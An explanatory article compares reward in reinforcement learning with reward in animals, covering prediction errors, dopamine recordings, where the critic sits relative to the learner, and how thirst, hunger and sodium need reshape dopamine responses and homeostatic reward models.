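# Internal reward in animals and designer-set reward in reinforcement learning

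## What reward means in the brain and in machine learning

In reinforcement learning, a learner improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that rates how things are going, and shifts toward whatever brought higher numbers. The term refers both to a branch of machine learning, whose methods have trained programs to play backgammon and chess at master level, and to a family of theories about how animals learn from food, water and other rewards. The two developed together. Psychologists who studied conditioning supplied the first ideas, computer scientists turned these into algorithms in the 1980s, and in the 1990s neuroscientists found brain cells whose firing closely resembled a quantity from the algorithms.

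In reinforcement learning, a person decides what counts as reward. A programmer may give a chess program +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A mouse's own nervous system has to turn a piece of cheese into something that works like a +1, by rules that evolution shaped, and a mouse that has just eaten may get much less than +1 from the same piece. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) notes briefly that design goals fix the equivalent of reward in an engineered system, while an animal values a stimulus according to its internal state and past experience.

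### The reinforcement learning loop

The theory divides the world into an agent, which learns and chooses, and an environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. At each time step, the agent observes the current state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward signal, which is a single number.

Suppose a mouse is in a corridor that forks. The state is the mouse's position, the actions at the fork are left and right, and the reward signal is 1 when the mouse eats the cheese at the end of the left arm and 0 otherwise. The reward function is the rule that produces those 1s and 0s. The policy is the mouse's rule for what to do at each position, such as "at the fork, go left".

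The fork itself pays nothing, so an agent that went by the reward signal alone would have no reason to head there. What makes the fork worth reaching is its value, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from that point on. The usual definition counts later reward for less:

V(t) = E[ r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + … ]

Here r is the reward signal, E means the average over what might happen, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, cheese two steps away adds 0.81 to the value of the present state. The agent has to learn values from experience, whereas the reward function is given as part of the problem. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, match this distinction to an older one in psychology. The reward function corresponds to primary reward, which is rewarding because of evolution, not earlier learning. Learned values correspond to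 secondary reward, such as a sound that becomes rewarding because it reliably comes before food.

In model-free learning, the agent chooses actions using values learned from past reward, without predicting what each action will lead to. In model-based planning, it predicts each action's outcome and judges how good that outcome would be now.

According to Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, a well-posed problem needs some bounded function from states (or states and actions) to reward numbers, but the theory leaves out the process behind that function. Barto counts this omission as an advantage, because the same algorithms then work for many kinds of problem. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, agree that it makes the theory more general but also call it a weakness, because it postpones the question of what reward functions are like.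 The omission is a bigger problem for someone modelling a mouse than for an engineer, because the mouse's reward function is part of what the modeller is trying to find out.

### A prediction error, worked through

Most of the algorithms learn from the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward predicted. Suppose a mouse always hears a sound just before it gets a piece of cheese, and the cheese is worth 1. On the first trial, the mouse predicts 0 and gets 1, so the error is 1 − 0 = 1. The mouse then moves its prediction toward the reward it received by a fraction of the error. This fraction is called the learning rate, and in this example it is 0.5.

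| Trial | Prediction at the sound | Reward | Error | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no cheese) | 0.875 | 0 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

The cheese is worth 1 on each of the first three trials, but the prediction errors shrink from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 as the cheese becomes less surprising. They would keep halving if the cheese kept coming.

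This is the core of a model that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, and it accounts for a result that was hard to explain with earlier theories. Researchers train an animal until one cue fully predicts food, then add a second cue alongside the first. The animal learns almost nothing about the second cue, even though food still follows every time. Leon Kamin first showed this in rats, and psychologists call it blocking. Under the error rule, the first cue already predicts 1 and the food delivers 1, so the error is 0 and the second cue gains no predictive value.

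The Rescorla–Wagner model works trial by trial and has no clock. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto supplied one in the 1980s with temporal difference learning, which compares each prediction with the next one as well as with the reward:

δ(t) = r(t) + γ·V(t+1) − V(t)

The error δ (delta) is positive when things turn out, or start to look, better than expected. After long training, the mouse hears the sound without warning and its expected reward jumps from 0 to 1. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, the error at the sound is 0 + 1 − 0 = +1. When the cheese then arrives as predicted, the mouse expects no further reward, so the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The positive error has therefore moved from the cheese to the sound over training. If somebody withholds the cheese, the error when it should have arrived is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

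### What the dopamine recordings found

Schultz and colleagues described the same pattern in midbrain neurons that send dopamine, a chemical messenger, to regions involved in motivation and goal-directed behaviour. They recorded from these neurons one at a time in alert monkeys. In one task, a small light came on, and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice.

Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and by then the neurons fired at the light and no longer at the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, firing fell well below its resting rate just when the juice would have arrived. This was more than a second after the light, with no other stimulus in between to mark the time. The burst at the light, the unchanged firing at the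 expected juice and the dip at the missing juice correspond to the +1, 0 and −1 of the worked example.

The details also fit fairly well. Between 55 and 80 percent of the dopamine neurons responded this way. A morsel of apple and a drop of juice produced much the same burst, as expected if the burst stands for a single number, while a puff of air to the hand or a drop of saline in the mouth did not. The 2010 review *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* adds that the response grows with the size of the error, and that when a reward is late, firing dips at the time it was expected and bursts when it arrives. Dips are harder to interpret than bursts because a neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero.

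Recordings can only show a correlation. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a causal test by Steinberg and colleagues, who used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking procedure. The rats learned about a cue that blocking would otherwise have prevented them from learning about, because the artificial burst of dopamine activity replaced the missing surprise. Other laboratories have found error-like signals in several species and with several recording methods, though researchers still dispute what else dopamine signals.

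The recordings show that the dopamine burst is distinct from the reward, though people often call dopamine the brain's reward signal. By the end of training, the juice no longer drew a burst, yet the monkey still worked for it and drank it. If the burst were the reward, a well-trained monkey would be getting no reward from the juice. In the equation, the reward r is one of the terms used to compute the error δ, so it has to come from somewhere else. Schultz and colleagues list access to a measure of reward value first among the things a neural system would need to compute the error, and their model takes that measure as given. So even if the dopamine account is entirely right, it explains what the brain does with r but not how the brain arrives at r.

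### Juice and the signal the brain makes of it

In everyday speech and most papers on animal learning, "reward" means an object, such as juice, but a learning rule can't take an object as input. Schultz (2015) points out in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* that the eye has receptors for light and the tongue has receptors for taste, but no organ has a receptor for reward. The brain senses sweetness, wetness and colour, but measuring these properties wouldn't reveal the juice's value to a monkey, meaning how hard the monkey will work for a sip. Schultz attributes this value to the brain's own assessment of how useful the object is for survival and reproduction. Experimenters have to infer the value from what the animal approaches and chooses.

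Barto wants machine learning to keep the same distinction. He argues that what the algorithms call "reward" should be called the reward signal, because it is much more like the output of a brain's reward system than like an object in the world. Barto and colleagues note that a reward signal can occur even when nobody has given the animal anything, and that the signal from food depends on how full the animal is as well as on the food.

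### Two diagrams of the same loop

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning has two boxes, the agent and the environment. One arrow carries actions from the agent to the environment, and two others carry states and reward signals back. The reward signals come from the critic, a component inside the environment that computes them from states. Read naively, with the agent as the mouse and the environment as the maze, the diagram implies that the maze produces the rewards.

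Singh and colleagues call that reading "seriously misleading" for anyone who wants to relate the theory to animals. They instead split the environment in two. The external environment includes the maze, the cheese and the weather. The internal environment is inside the animal's skin but outside the agent, the part that learns from reward, and it contains the critic. In their diagram, a box labelled "organism" encloses the internal environment and the agent. The organism receives sensations from the external environment and acts on it. The agent interacts only with the internal environment, receiving states and reward signals from it and sending decisions to it, so every reward signal an animal receives comes from inside the animal.

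Barto defines the agent as the component within an animal or robot that handles reward-based learning, not the whole animal or robot. An organism might contain several such components, each with its own reward signal. An agent's actions might include releasing a hormone, not only movements. According to Barto, a pat on the head, water when the animal is thirsty, or recalling a memory can all trigger a reward signal.

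Singh and colleagues give the dopamine system as an example of where an animal generates its reward signals. This is slightly imprecise, because in the 1997 account dopamine neurons carry the prediction error and the reward itself comes from elsewhere. The critic would then be in a different part of the brain but still inside the organism, so their main claim stands.

The second diagram adds a place for the body. Barto writes the state as a pair, one part internal and one part external, and lets the reward signal depend on both. He describes an experiment by Mollenauer that shows why a theory of behaviour needs the internal part. Rats learned to run down an alley for food while hungry. Mollenauer then tested them in the same alley with the same food, changing only their internal state by not depriving them of food first. They ran more slowly straight away, before they'd had any chance to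 discover that food is less rewarding when they're full.

### Is the difference only notation?

In *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Ott (2019) contrasts organisms, which generate their rewards internally, with reinforcement learning agents, which get theirs externally, as points in a video game or a win or loss at chess. Ott thinks external reward is a flaw because the designer fixes it in advance, so the agent can't revise what a stimulus is worth. He thinks an agent with real autonomy should be able to assess a stimulus and assign its own reward to it. His example is soccer, where a goal elates whole countries even though nothing in human anatomy makes a ball crossing a line feel good.

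Ott makes two claims, one about where reward comes from and one about whether the learner can alter it. The second diagram shows why the first claim is wrong. An animal's critic is outside its learning component, just as a chess program's is, and the code that scores a chess game may well run on the same computer as the code that learns from the score. The claim about altering reward is more interesting, but the soccer fan example doesn't establish it. The fan's reward function may have changed, or it may have stayed the same while the fan learned to value goals because of what came with them, such as company or a parent's approval. The latter happens all the time in ordinary reinforcement learning. The mouse, for example, came to value the fork in the corridor even though its reward function doesn't assign any reward to forks.

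A sceptic can go further and argue that it never matters where the boundary is placed. If a programmer moves the lines that compute +1 and −1 from the chess program's "environment" file to its "agent" file, the learner still gets the same numbers at the same moments, makes the same updates and ends up with the same policy. By this argument, the second diagram differs from the first only in having an extra box drawn around part of it.

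Jiang (2019) gives the sceptic formal support in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*. The paper considers programs that learn Atari games from the screen, usually after shrinking the image. The shrinking can be counted as part of the environment or part of the agent. Jiang shows that for many algorithms this choice is purely subjective, because the algorithm behaves identically either way once the designer has fixed how the program represents its estimates.

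Mathematical guarantees about the algorithm can change, though, as Jiang's smallest example shows. There are two equally likely situations, A and B, and only one available action, which gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can represent only one estimate, 0.5, for both situations. The same problem can also be described as a single situation in which a fair coin toss determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. The learner can't tell the two descriptions apart, and its average reward is 0.5 under either. But its estimate is exactly right under the second description and has a mean squared error of 0.25 under the first. The standard theorem subtracts a penalty for that error, so it guarantees a return of 0.5 under the second description but only 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 under the first.

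Jiang moves a step that processes observations, whereas the sceptic wants to move the reward function, so Jiang's work supports the sceptic by analogy. I think the analogy is sound as long as the move doesn't change any number the learner receives.

The sceptic's argument has a limit, however, which Jiang's two situations show if A is "hungry", B is "fed", and the action is walking to the food. A learner that can't sense its own hunger finds the food rewarding half the time, apparently at random, and settles on a value of 0.5. A learner that can sense its hunger settles on 1 when hungry and 0 when fed, and if it also has the option of staying put, it can skip the walk when it is fed. The two learners behave differently, and redrawing the boxes can't make them equivalent, because one has information that the other lacks. The standard mathematics can describe both learners but doesn't determine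 which one is the right model of the mouse.

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent can't change arbitrarily as part of its environment. That includes muscles, bones and sense organs, and also the computation of reward, even though it presumably happens inside the body. The reward function defines the agent's task, and an agent that could set its reward at will would have no task left, because it could simply choose the highest value. The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, so an agent may still know exactly how its reward function works. Even then, it may find reward hard to get, much as a person can understand a Rubik's cube completely and fail to solve it.

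This is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Ott's proposal. An agent free to assign any reward to any stimulus could assign the maximum to sitting still. Ott presumably means something more constrained, since he describes brains in which learning gradually reshapes the dopamine response to a stimulus. But then the proposal depends on those constraints, which the word "internal" doesn't specify.

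Four questions help identify the differences between reward in animals and reward in reinforcement learning that remain whatever notation is used. They apply equally to a language model and a thirsty mouse.

1. Who set the rule for reward? For the chess program it was a programmer. For the mouse and its cheese it was evolution, which had no particular maze in mind.
2. Where is the reward computed? The physical location matters less than whether the computation lies outside the component that learns from it, and what that component can reach.
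3. What does the reward depend on? The chess program's depends on the result of the game. The mouse's depends on the cheese and on the state of its body, and in other cases it may depend on what the animal has learned.
4. Can the learner change it? A mouse that eats until it is full has lowered the reward from the next bite, but it has done so by changing an input to the rule. Changing the rule itself would mean that the same food, in the same bodily state, came to produce a different primary reward.

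## How thirst and hunger change the brain's response to food and water

The prediction-error equation has a term for reward but doesn't specify where that term comes from. In thirsty animals, neuroscientists have traced part of the route, from sensors in contact with the blood, through the hypothalamus (a region at the base of the brain that regulates hunger and thirst), to the dopamine neurons of the midbrain. Much of this work comes from Zachary Knight's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, so several of the studies below are not fully independent of each other.

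### From the blood to the dopamine neurons

Losing water raises the osmolality of an animal's blood, which is the concentration of salts and other particles dissolved in it. A barrier keeps most of the brain out of direct contact with the blood, but a few small structures lie outside it, including the subfornical organ in the forebrain. The review *Neural circuits underlying thirst and fluid homeostasis* describes how neurons there and in a neighbouring structure monitor osmolality and angiotensin II, a hormone that makes animals drink.

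Activating the subfornical neurons is enough to make mice drink. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, researchers activated them with light (optogenetics), and the mice licked for water 508 times on average, against 3 for controls. Stimulating the neurons for an hour had no effect if the stimulation ended before the water arrived. Hunger depends on different cells, the AgRP neurons of the hypothalamus, named after a protein they release. Fasting activates them, and activating them experimentally makes a well-fed mouse eat. Their effect on behaviour outlasts the stimulation.

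Dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, part of the midbrain, release dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, which helps drive animals toward rewards, and in other regions including the amygdala. Hsu, Bazzino and colleagues (2020), in *Thirst recruits phasic dopamine signaling through subfornical organ neurons*, tested whether thirst affects these neurons. They recorded from the ventral tegmental area of rats while presenting a cue that predicted water. Thirst increased the dopamine response to the cue, but hunger didn't. In rats that weren't short of water, angiotensin II also increased the response, while ghrelin, a hormone that causes hunger, did not. General arousal or deprivation would not explain this pattern.

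### One set of neurons, two needs

A rat that responds more to a water cue when thirsty might have dopamine neurons reserved for water. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) tested this by teaching 11 mice two tones. After one tone, a mouse could poke its nose into a port for a food pellet, and after the other, it could poke a second port for a drop of water. After a night without food, the mice completed 68% of food trials and 29% of water trials. After a night without water, they completed 28% of food trials and 70% of water trials.

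The dopamine responses to the tones followed the same pattern. The table gives the average peak response in standard deviations.

| Condition | Food tone | Water tone |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 7.58 | 4.62 |
| Thirsty | 4.41 | 8.40 |

The response to the tone for whatever the mouse lacked was nearly twice as large, but the other tone still produced a clear response. The researchers also imaged individual dopamine neurons through an implanted lens, and most responded to both tones (72% of 84 neurons in hungry mice and 62% of 69 in thirsty mice). *Dynamic processing of hunger and thirst by common mesolimbic neural ensembles* (Tan, Nöbauer and colleagues, 2022) found a similar overlap between food and water responses in the nucleus accumbens.

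The dopamine neurons that respond to the food and water tones overlap, so if hunger simply made these neurons more excitable, they would respond more to the water tone as well. Mamaligas and colleagues therefore think that need changes the neurons' inputs, perhaps at the axons that reach them or perhaps much earlier, where the brain processes sights and sounds.

The researchers also produced what they call virtual hunger by engineering AgRP neurons to respond to a drug and giving the drug to mice with free access to food and water. The average response to the food tone rose from 2.40 to 6.05, higher than the 3.62 in mice that had gone without food. The response to the water tone didn't change significantly. These mice had no shortage of energy, so the brain's signal of need raises the response whether or not the need is real.

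Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, traced more of this circuit. AgRP neurons don't connect directly to the ventral tegmental area. Activating them without food present didn't raise dopamine in the accumbens, but it made dopamine neurons easier to excite. In brain slices taken an hour after activation, each dopamine neuron received small inhibitory currents 0.62 times a second, compared with 1.32 times in controls. Excitatory currents stayed the same. When food appeared, the dopamine response was much larger than usual. Silencing AgRP neurons in hungry mice had the opposite effect.

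The researchers then stimulated six of the regions that AgRP neurons project to, one at a time. Stimulating the paraventricular hypothalamus raised the dopamine response to food the most. There, AgRP neurons release neuropeptide Y, which quiets a group of cells. Quieting those cells directly also raised the response. The lateral hypothalamus had little effect in this test, even though it has a large projection to the dopamine neurons.

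This explanation is incomplete, because less inhibition should strengthen a dopamine neuron's response to anything, yet AgRP activation lowered the response to cocaine. Bacharach and colleagues suggest that AgRP neurons might affect only food-specific dopamine neurons, or that hunger might change which inputs reach neurons that respond to many rewards. The overlap that Mamaligas and colleagues found favours the second possibility, at least for tones.

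The dopamine response to food also depends on learning. When mice with active AgRP neurons first encountered chocolate-flavoured pellets, the response was modest, but it was substantially larger once the mice had eaten the pellets before. Hunger was amplifying something they had learned about the pellets, so even the response to visible food isn't a pure measure of primary reward.

### Water in the mouth and water in the blood

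In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022) recorded dopamine neurons in mice during and after drinking. They withheld water overnight, then gave the mice a bottle for five minutes. As expected, some of the neurons (22%) became active in time with the licking. About ten minutes after the first lick, when the bottle was gone and the water was starting to change the blood, a second wave of activity began in 39% of the neurons.

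Several tests linked the second wave to rehydration. Mice that have never had moderately salty water will drink it, although it dehydrates them. Drinking it produced the first wave but not the second. Water delivered straight into the stomach produced the second wave, which lasted about half an hour. Injecting water into the abdomen activated many of the neurons, and injecting concentrated salt inhibited them, on the same timescale as the changes in blood osmolality. Lowering blood volume or blood pressure had much smaller effects, even though both influence thirst.

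The rehydration signal reaches the dopamine neurons through inhibitory neurons in the lateral hypothalamus, and silencing those neurons blocked the dopamine response to water in the stomach. Activating thirst neurons in the subfornical organ made sated mice drink voraciously but barely changed dopamine activity by itself, though it did increase the dopamine response when water followed. These thirst neurons control how strongly dopamine neurons respond to a given amount of rehydration, and the rehydration signal is separate.

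Grove and colleagues also showed that mice learn from the delayed signal. Each lick of one flavoured drink triggered an infusion of water into the stomach, and each lick of another triggered an equal infusion of saline. After three one-hour sessions with each drink, the mice strongly preferred the flavour that had come with water, even in a test without infusions. In a second version, the mice could drink only for the first ten minutes of each session. Silencing their dopamine neurons for the remaining fifty minutes stopped them from learning the preference, even though the neurons had worked normally while the mice drank.

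### A separate route for nutrients

Food has its own delayed signal, which goes to a different part of the brain. Grove, Hakimi and colleagues (2025), in *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, repeated the flavour experiment with glucose infusions. Over six days of training, control mice went from choosing the glucose-paired flavour 35% of the time to 81%. Mice whose dopamine neurons were silent during training went from 48% to 53%. These mice could still learn to avoid a flavour that came with a toxin, so dopamine neurons aren't necessary for every kind of learning about food.

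Nutrients infused into the gut released dopamine in the front part of the basolateral amygdala, mainly on the left side of the brain, but not in the nucleus accumbens. To test whether this dopamine could replace the nutrients, the researchers gave mice two calorie-free drinks with different flavours and stimulated dopamine release 20 seconds after the mice drank one of them. Stimulation in the front of the amygdala taught the mice to prefer that flavour, but stimulation at four other sites did not. Yet the mice wouldn't work to receive the amygdala stimulation on its own, and it didn't change how much they ate.

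In the standard reinforcement learning equation, any reward should be able to strengthen any behaviour that leads to it. But dopamine in the front of the amygdala changes which flavour a mouse prefers and has little other effect. Water shows a similar restriction. According to the 2022 paper, earlier attempts to train animals to work for fluid infused into the stomach, without drinking, had failed. Barto's suggestion that one organism may contain several learning components, each with its own reward signal, fits these results better than a single reward signal does.

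### Which event is the primary reward?

Drinking relieves thirst long before the water reaches the blood. The review *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation* reports that gargling alone eases thirst in dehydrated people for about 15 minutes. The obvious explanation is that water in the mouth is innately satisfying.

Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, tested that idea with sham drinking, in which an animal drinks but doesn't absorb the water. Sham drinking quickly inhibited the brain's thirst neurons in proportion to the amount drunk, and the inhibition lasted for tens of minutes after the animal stopped. Licking or swallowing alone had no such effect, so water had to pass through the mouth. The inhibition faded after repeated sham drinking. *The Neural Basis of Pre-gastric Satiation*, a dissertation from the same university,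 reports the same weakening in rats and places the neurons in the median preoptic nucleus, near the subfornical organ. The quick relief is therefore a learned prediction that rehydration will follow, and the animal revises it when drinking no longer rehydrates it.

That makes it hard to say which of at least three events is the primary reward, since a primary reward's effect doesn't depend on earlier learning.

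One candidate for an innate reward is water in the mouth. Liu and colleagues' result counts against this, but not decisively, because they measured how well water quenches thirst. Water on the tongue could still be innately rewarding even if its ability to quiet thirst neurons is learned. Recording dopamine neurons during repeated sham drinking would help show whether the reward is innate or learned. If the dopamine burst at each lick faded along with the quenching, the reward was probably learned.

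Another candidate is relief, when activity in the thirst neurons falls. Experiments reviewed in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* indicate that activating thirst neurons in the subfornical organ is unpleasant, which gives the idea some intuitive appeal. But if relief is a reward, it doesn't seem to work through a burst of dopamine. *Temporally and Spatially Distinct Thirst Satiation Signals* reports that drinking triggered dopamine release but a reduction in thirst did not. Activating the neurons that turn thirst off also failed to activate dopamine neurons in mice short of water.

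Rehydration of the blood is the strongest candidate for the primary reward. It activates dopamine neurons even when the water is injected, a route the mouse has had no chance to learn about, and Grove and colleagues showed that it can teach a mouse to like a flavour. If this is right, the taste of water is a secondary reward, which the mouse learns to value because rehydration follows ten minutes later. However, attempts to train animals to work for stomach infusions have failed, so rehydration may be a primary reward for learning about flavours but not for learning about actions.

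### What a dopamine response leaves undetermined

None of these recordings measures r directly. A response to a tone reflects what the mouse expects, and Mamaligas and colleagues' mice had already earned water while thirsty. They may have learned the tone's value when they are thirsty, just as they might learn its value in a particular room. Experiments that give an animal its first salt deficit avoid this problem.

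Dopamine responses at delivery can't alone show how rewarding an animal finds food or water. In thirsty mice, individual dopamine neurons responded far more to the water tone than to the food tone, yet they responded about equally to the delivery of water and food (2.82 and 2.85). If dopamine carries a prediction error, the response at delivery is reward minus prediction, so equal responses can come from unequal rewards. For example, water worth 3 to a mouse that predicted 2 gives an error of 1, and so does food worth 1 to a mouse that predicted 0.

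### Prediction error or performance?

Some neuroscientists doubt that dopamine carries a prediction error. In *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) held mice's heads still and measured the small forces the mice exerted during a task in which a stimulus predicted a reward. Some dopamine neurons were active when a mouse pushed forward and others when it pushed backward, whether or not it expected a reward. Force and licking accounted for all the changes in dopamine activity that other researchers attribute to the size, probability or omission of a reward. Changing dopamine activity with light immediately altered the mice's movements but didn't affect learning.

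If Bakhurin and colleagues are right, the gating experiments need another interpretation, because thirsty mice also move differently. In Mamaligas and colleagues' task, thirsty mice reached the water port in a median of 1.9 seconds and the food port in 2.9 seconds. A bigger dopamine response to the water tone might therefore reflect a more vigorous approach rather than how good the water is. *Dopamine dynamics in nucleus accumbens across reward-based learning of goal-directed whisker-to-lick sensorimotor transformations in mice* offers a partial check. It reports more dopamine release on rewarded trials than on unrewarded trials with similar licking, but it couldn't rule out differences in other movements.

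Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard has looked for the circuit that would compute a prediction error. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, began by replacing reward with a pulse of light that released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. An odour came before most of the pulses. Over days of training, the dopamine neurons began to respond to the odour, and their activity began to dip when an expected pulse didn't come. These effects were real but small, about 5% of the response to an unexpected drop of water. Accumbens neurons with D1 dopamine receptors also came to respond more to the odour, as expected if their activity represents value.

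The researchers then activated the D1 neurons directly in untrained mice. Dopamine activity jumped when the stimulation began and fell below its resting level when it ended. The temporal difference equation predicts both changes if the stimulation takes the place of value V and there is no reward. While V stays constant, the equation gives an error of γV − V, which is slightly negative whenever γ is less than 1. With V at 1 and γ at 0.9, for example, the error is −0.1. As predicted, dopamine activity settled below its resting level during long stimulation, and it settled lower when the stimulation was stronger.

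Activating D1 neurons might make a mouse move, but the dopamine neurons began to respond in under 50 milliseconds, which leaves little time for movement to be the cause. An experiment with real water gives better evidence against the performance account. When Campbell and colleagues silenced part of the accumbens with a drug, the dopamine response to predicted water rose sharply, while the response to unpredicted water stayed the same. This fits the idea that the drug removed the prediction from "reward minus prediction". Mouth movements increased for both predicted and unpredicted water, so they can't explain the difference. But the researchers used video of the face and didn't measure the forces that Bakhurin and colleagues consider decisive.

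Even if a circuit computes an error, the animal might not learn from it. In Mesa (2026), *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, a news report on the work, the psychologist Kauê Costa says the case would be stronger if the stimulation changed the mice's choices. The flavour experiments give better evidence on whether dopamine affects learning. Grove and colleagues silenced dopamine neurons after the mice had finished drinking, when there was no licking left to invigorate, and the mice failed to learn. A defender of the performance account could reply that this activity lasts for minutes, while the account concerns fast bursts. But *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment in which researchers stimulated dopamine release whenever a freely moving mouse made a particular movement. The mouse made that movement more often, and the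 increase persisted after the stimulation stopped.

The evidence is hard to reconcile with a dopamine system that affects only performance. It fits better with one that affects both performance and learning, as Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*. That group includes Uchida, so the two sides are closer than they were. Movement is still a reason for caution about the gating experiments in particular. It is also still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value, as the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw says in Mesa's report.

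### The four questions for a thirsty or hungry mouse

Evolution set the rule for reward by shaping the animal's sensors, and that rule can be indirect. Grove and colleagues found that glucose in the gut triggers dopamine release in the amygdala but fructose doesn't, although both sugars supply energy, because only glucose activates a particular transporter in the intestine. The transporter's activation is a good enough guide to nourishment in most of a mouse's meals.

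No single site is known to compute the reward from food and water. Sensors in the gut and near the blood detect what has arrived, thirst and hunger neurons adjust how strongly the brain responds to it, and the hypothalamus relays the result. All of these lie outside the accumbens and amygdala circuits where dopamine changes later behaviour. The critic, meaning the parts that compute reward, is therefore inside the animal but largely separate from the parts that learn from it.

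The reward depends on what the animal consumes and on the state of its body as the brain measures it. Learning changes the dopamine response to food and water, but whether it also changes the primary reward depends on which event is the primary reward.

**Can the learner change the reward rule?** Drinking changes thirst and eating changes hunger, which are inputs to the rule. Sham drinking changes the animal's prediction that water in the mouth will lead to rehydration. If rehydration is the primary reward, neither drinking nor sham drinking changes the rule, and none of these experiments shows a mouse altering its response to rehydration at a given level of thirst. If water in the mouth is the primary reward, the question stays open until an experiment tests whether the dopamine burst it triggers persists after repeated sham drinking.

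## Sodium appetite and the homeostatic model of reward

Laboratory animals have experienced hunger and thirst before an experiment begins, but usually not sodium deficiency. Their diets contain plenty of salt, and as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) notes, they almost never run short of it. A researcher can therefore make a rat sodium-deficient for the first time and observe how it behaves before it has learned anything in that state.

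In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) paired a metal lever with an intensely salty solution, which they compared to the Dead Sea. Each time the lever slid briefly into the rat's chamber, the solution flowed into the rat's mouth. The rats found it disgusting and learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then depleted the rats of sodium for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, even though they had always found the solution unpleasant and had not yet tasted it while sodium-depleted.

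A simple model-free learner would have stored a negative value for the lever and raised it only after something good followed the lever, which had never happened. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates how attractive a cue is at each encounter, by combining what the animal has learned about the cue with the current state of its body.

### How need changes the dopamine response to salt

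Dopamine recordings show a similar reversal for the taste of salt itself. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that when rats with normal sodium levels tasted a salty solution, the activity of their dopamine neurons fell below its resting level. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar had.

Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system*, tested whether the response could reverse and then reverse back in the same mice. They restricted the mice's water, then their salt, then their water again. In each phase the mice licked a spout for single drops of water or salt water, with the strongest salt water slightly saltier than the sea. When the mice were short of water, dopamine activity rose for water, but for the strongest salt water it rose briefly and then fell below its resting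 level. When they were short of sodium, activity rose for salt and fell for water, which would have diluted their remaining sodium further. The first pattern returned when water was restricted again. The researchers found these changes in both the activity of dopamine neurons and dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens.

The experiment with these mice does not replicate the lever result, because before the test the mice had practised licking for salt water for at least three days while short of sodium. Their licking also rose and fell with the dopamine response in every phase, so a defender of the performance account could attribute that response to the licking.

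Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) give better evidence on that point in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch*. They delivered salt solution directly into rats' mouths, so the rats did not have to lick for it. Only depleted rats responded with appetitive behaviour, and dopamine release in the accumbens followed a similar pattern. With a concentrated solution, both responses faded during the session. In rats that reached satiation, the change was sharp and came only after they had received enough sodium to replace what depletion typically removes. Dopamine release fell just before appetitive behaviour did, which is hard to explain if the behaviour was driving the dopamine.

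### Reward as a reduction in drive

A reward function for salt has to assign opposite values to the same drop of salt water, depending on the body's need for sodium. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a rule that does this. They start from an idea the psychologist Clark Hull developed in the 1940s, that rewards are rewarding because they reduce bodily needs.

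The model represents the body as a list of levels H, such as sodium, water and temperature, each with a setpoint h*. Drive D measures how far the levels are from their setpoints:

D(H) = ( |h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

The numbers n and m control the shape of the function. If an outcome changes the levels by K, its reward is the drive before minus the drive after:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

A single fixed rule can assign the same dose of sodium a positive reward in a depleted rat and a negative reward in a replete one. In a simple example with sodium as the only variable, the setpoint is 100, drive is the squared distance from it, and reward is the fall in drive. A depleted rat at 90 has a drive of 10² = 100. A dose of 5 brings its level to 95 and its drive to 25, so the reward is 100 − 25 = +75. In a replete rat at 100, the same dose overshoots the setpoint and raises drive from 0 to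 25, so the reward is −25.

At a level of 90, the reward rises from 75 for a dose of 5 to 100 for a dose of 10, then falls to 75 for a dose of 15 and zero for a dose of 20. Older models, which multiply the size of a reward by the animal's level of need, predict that more is always better, so experiments with large doses could distinguish them from this one. The same curve makes the agent avoid gambles. A certain dose of 5 gives a reward of 75, while a coin toss between 0 and 10 gives an average reward of 50, although the average dose is the same.

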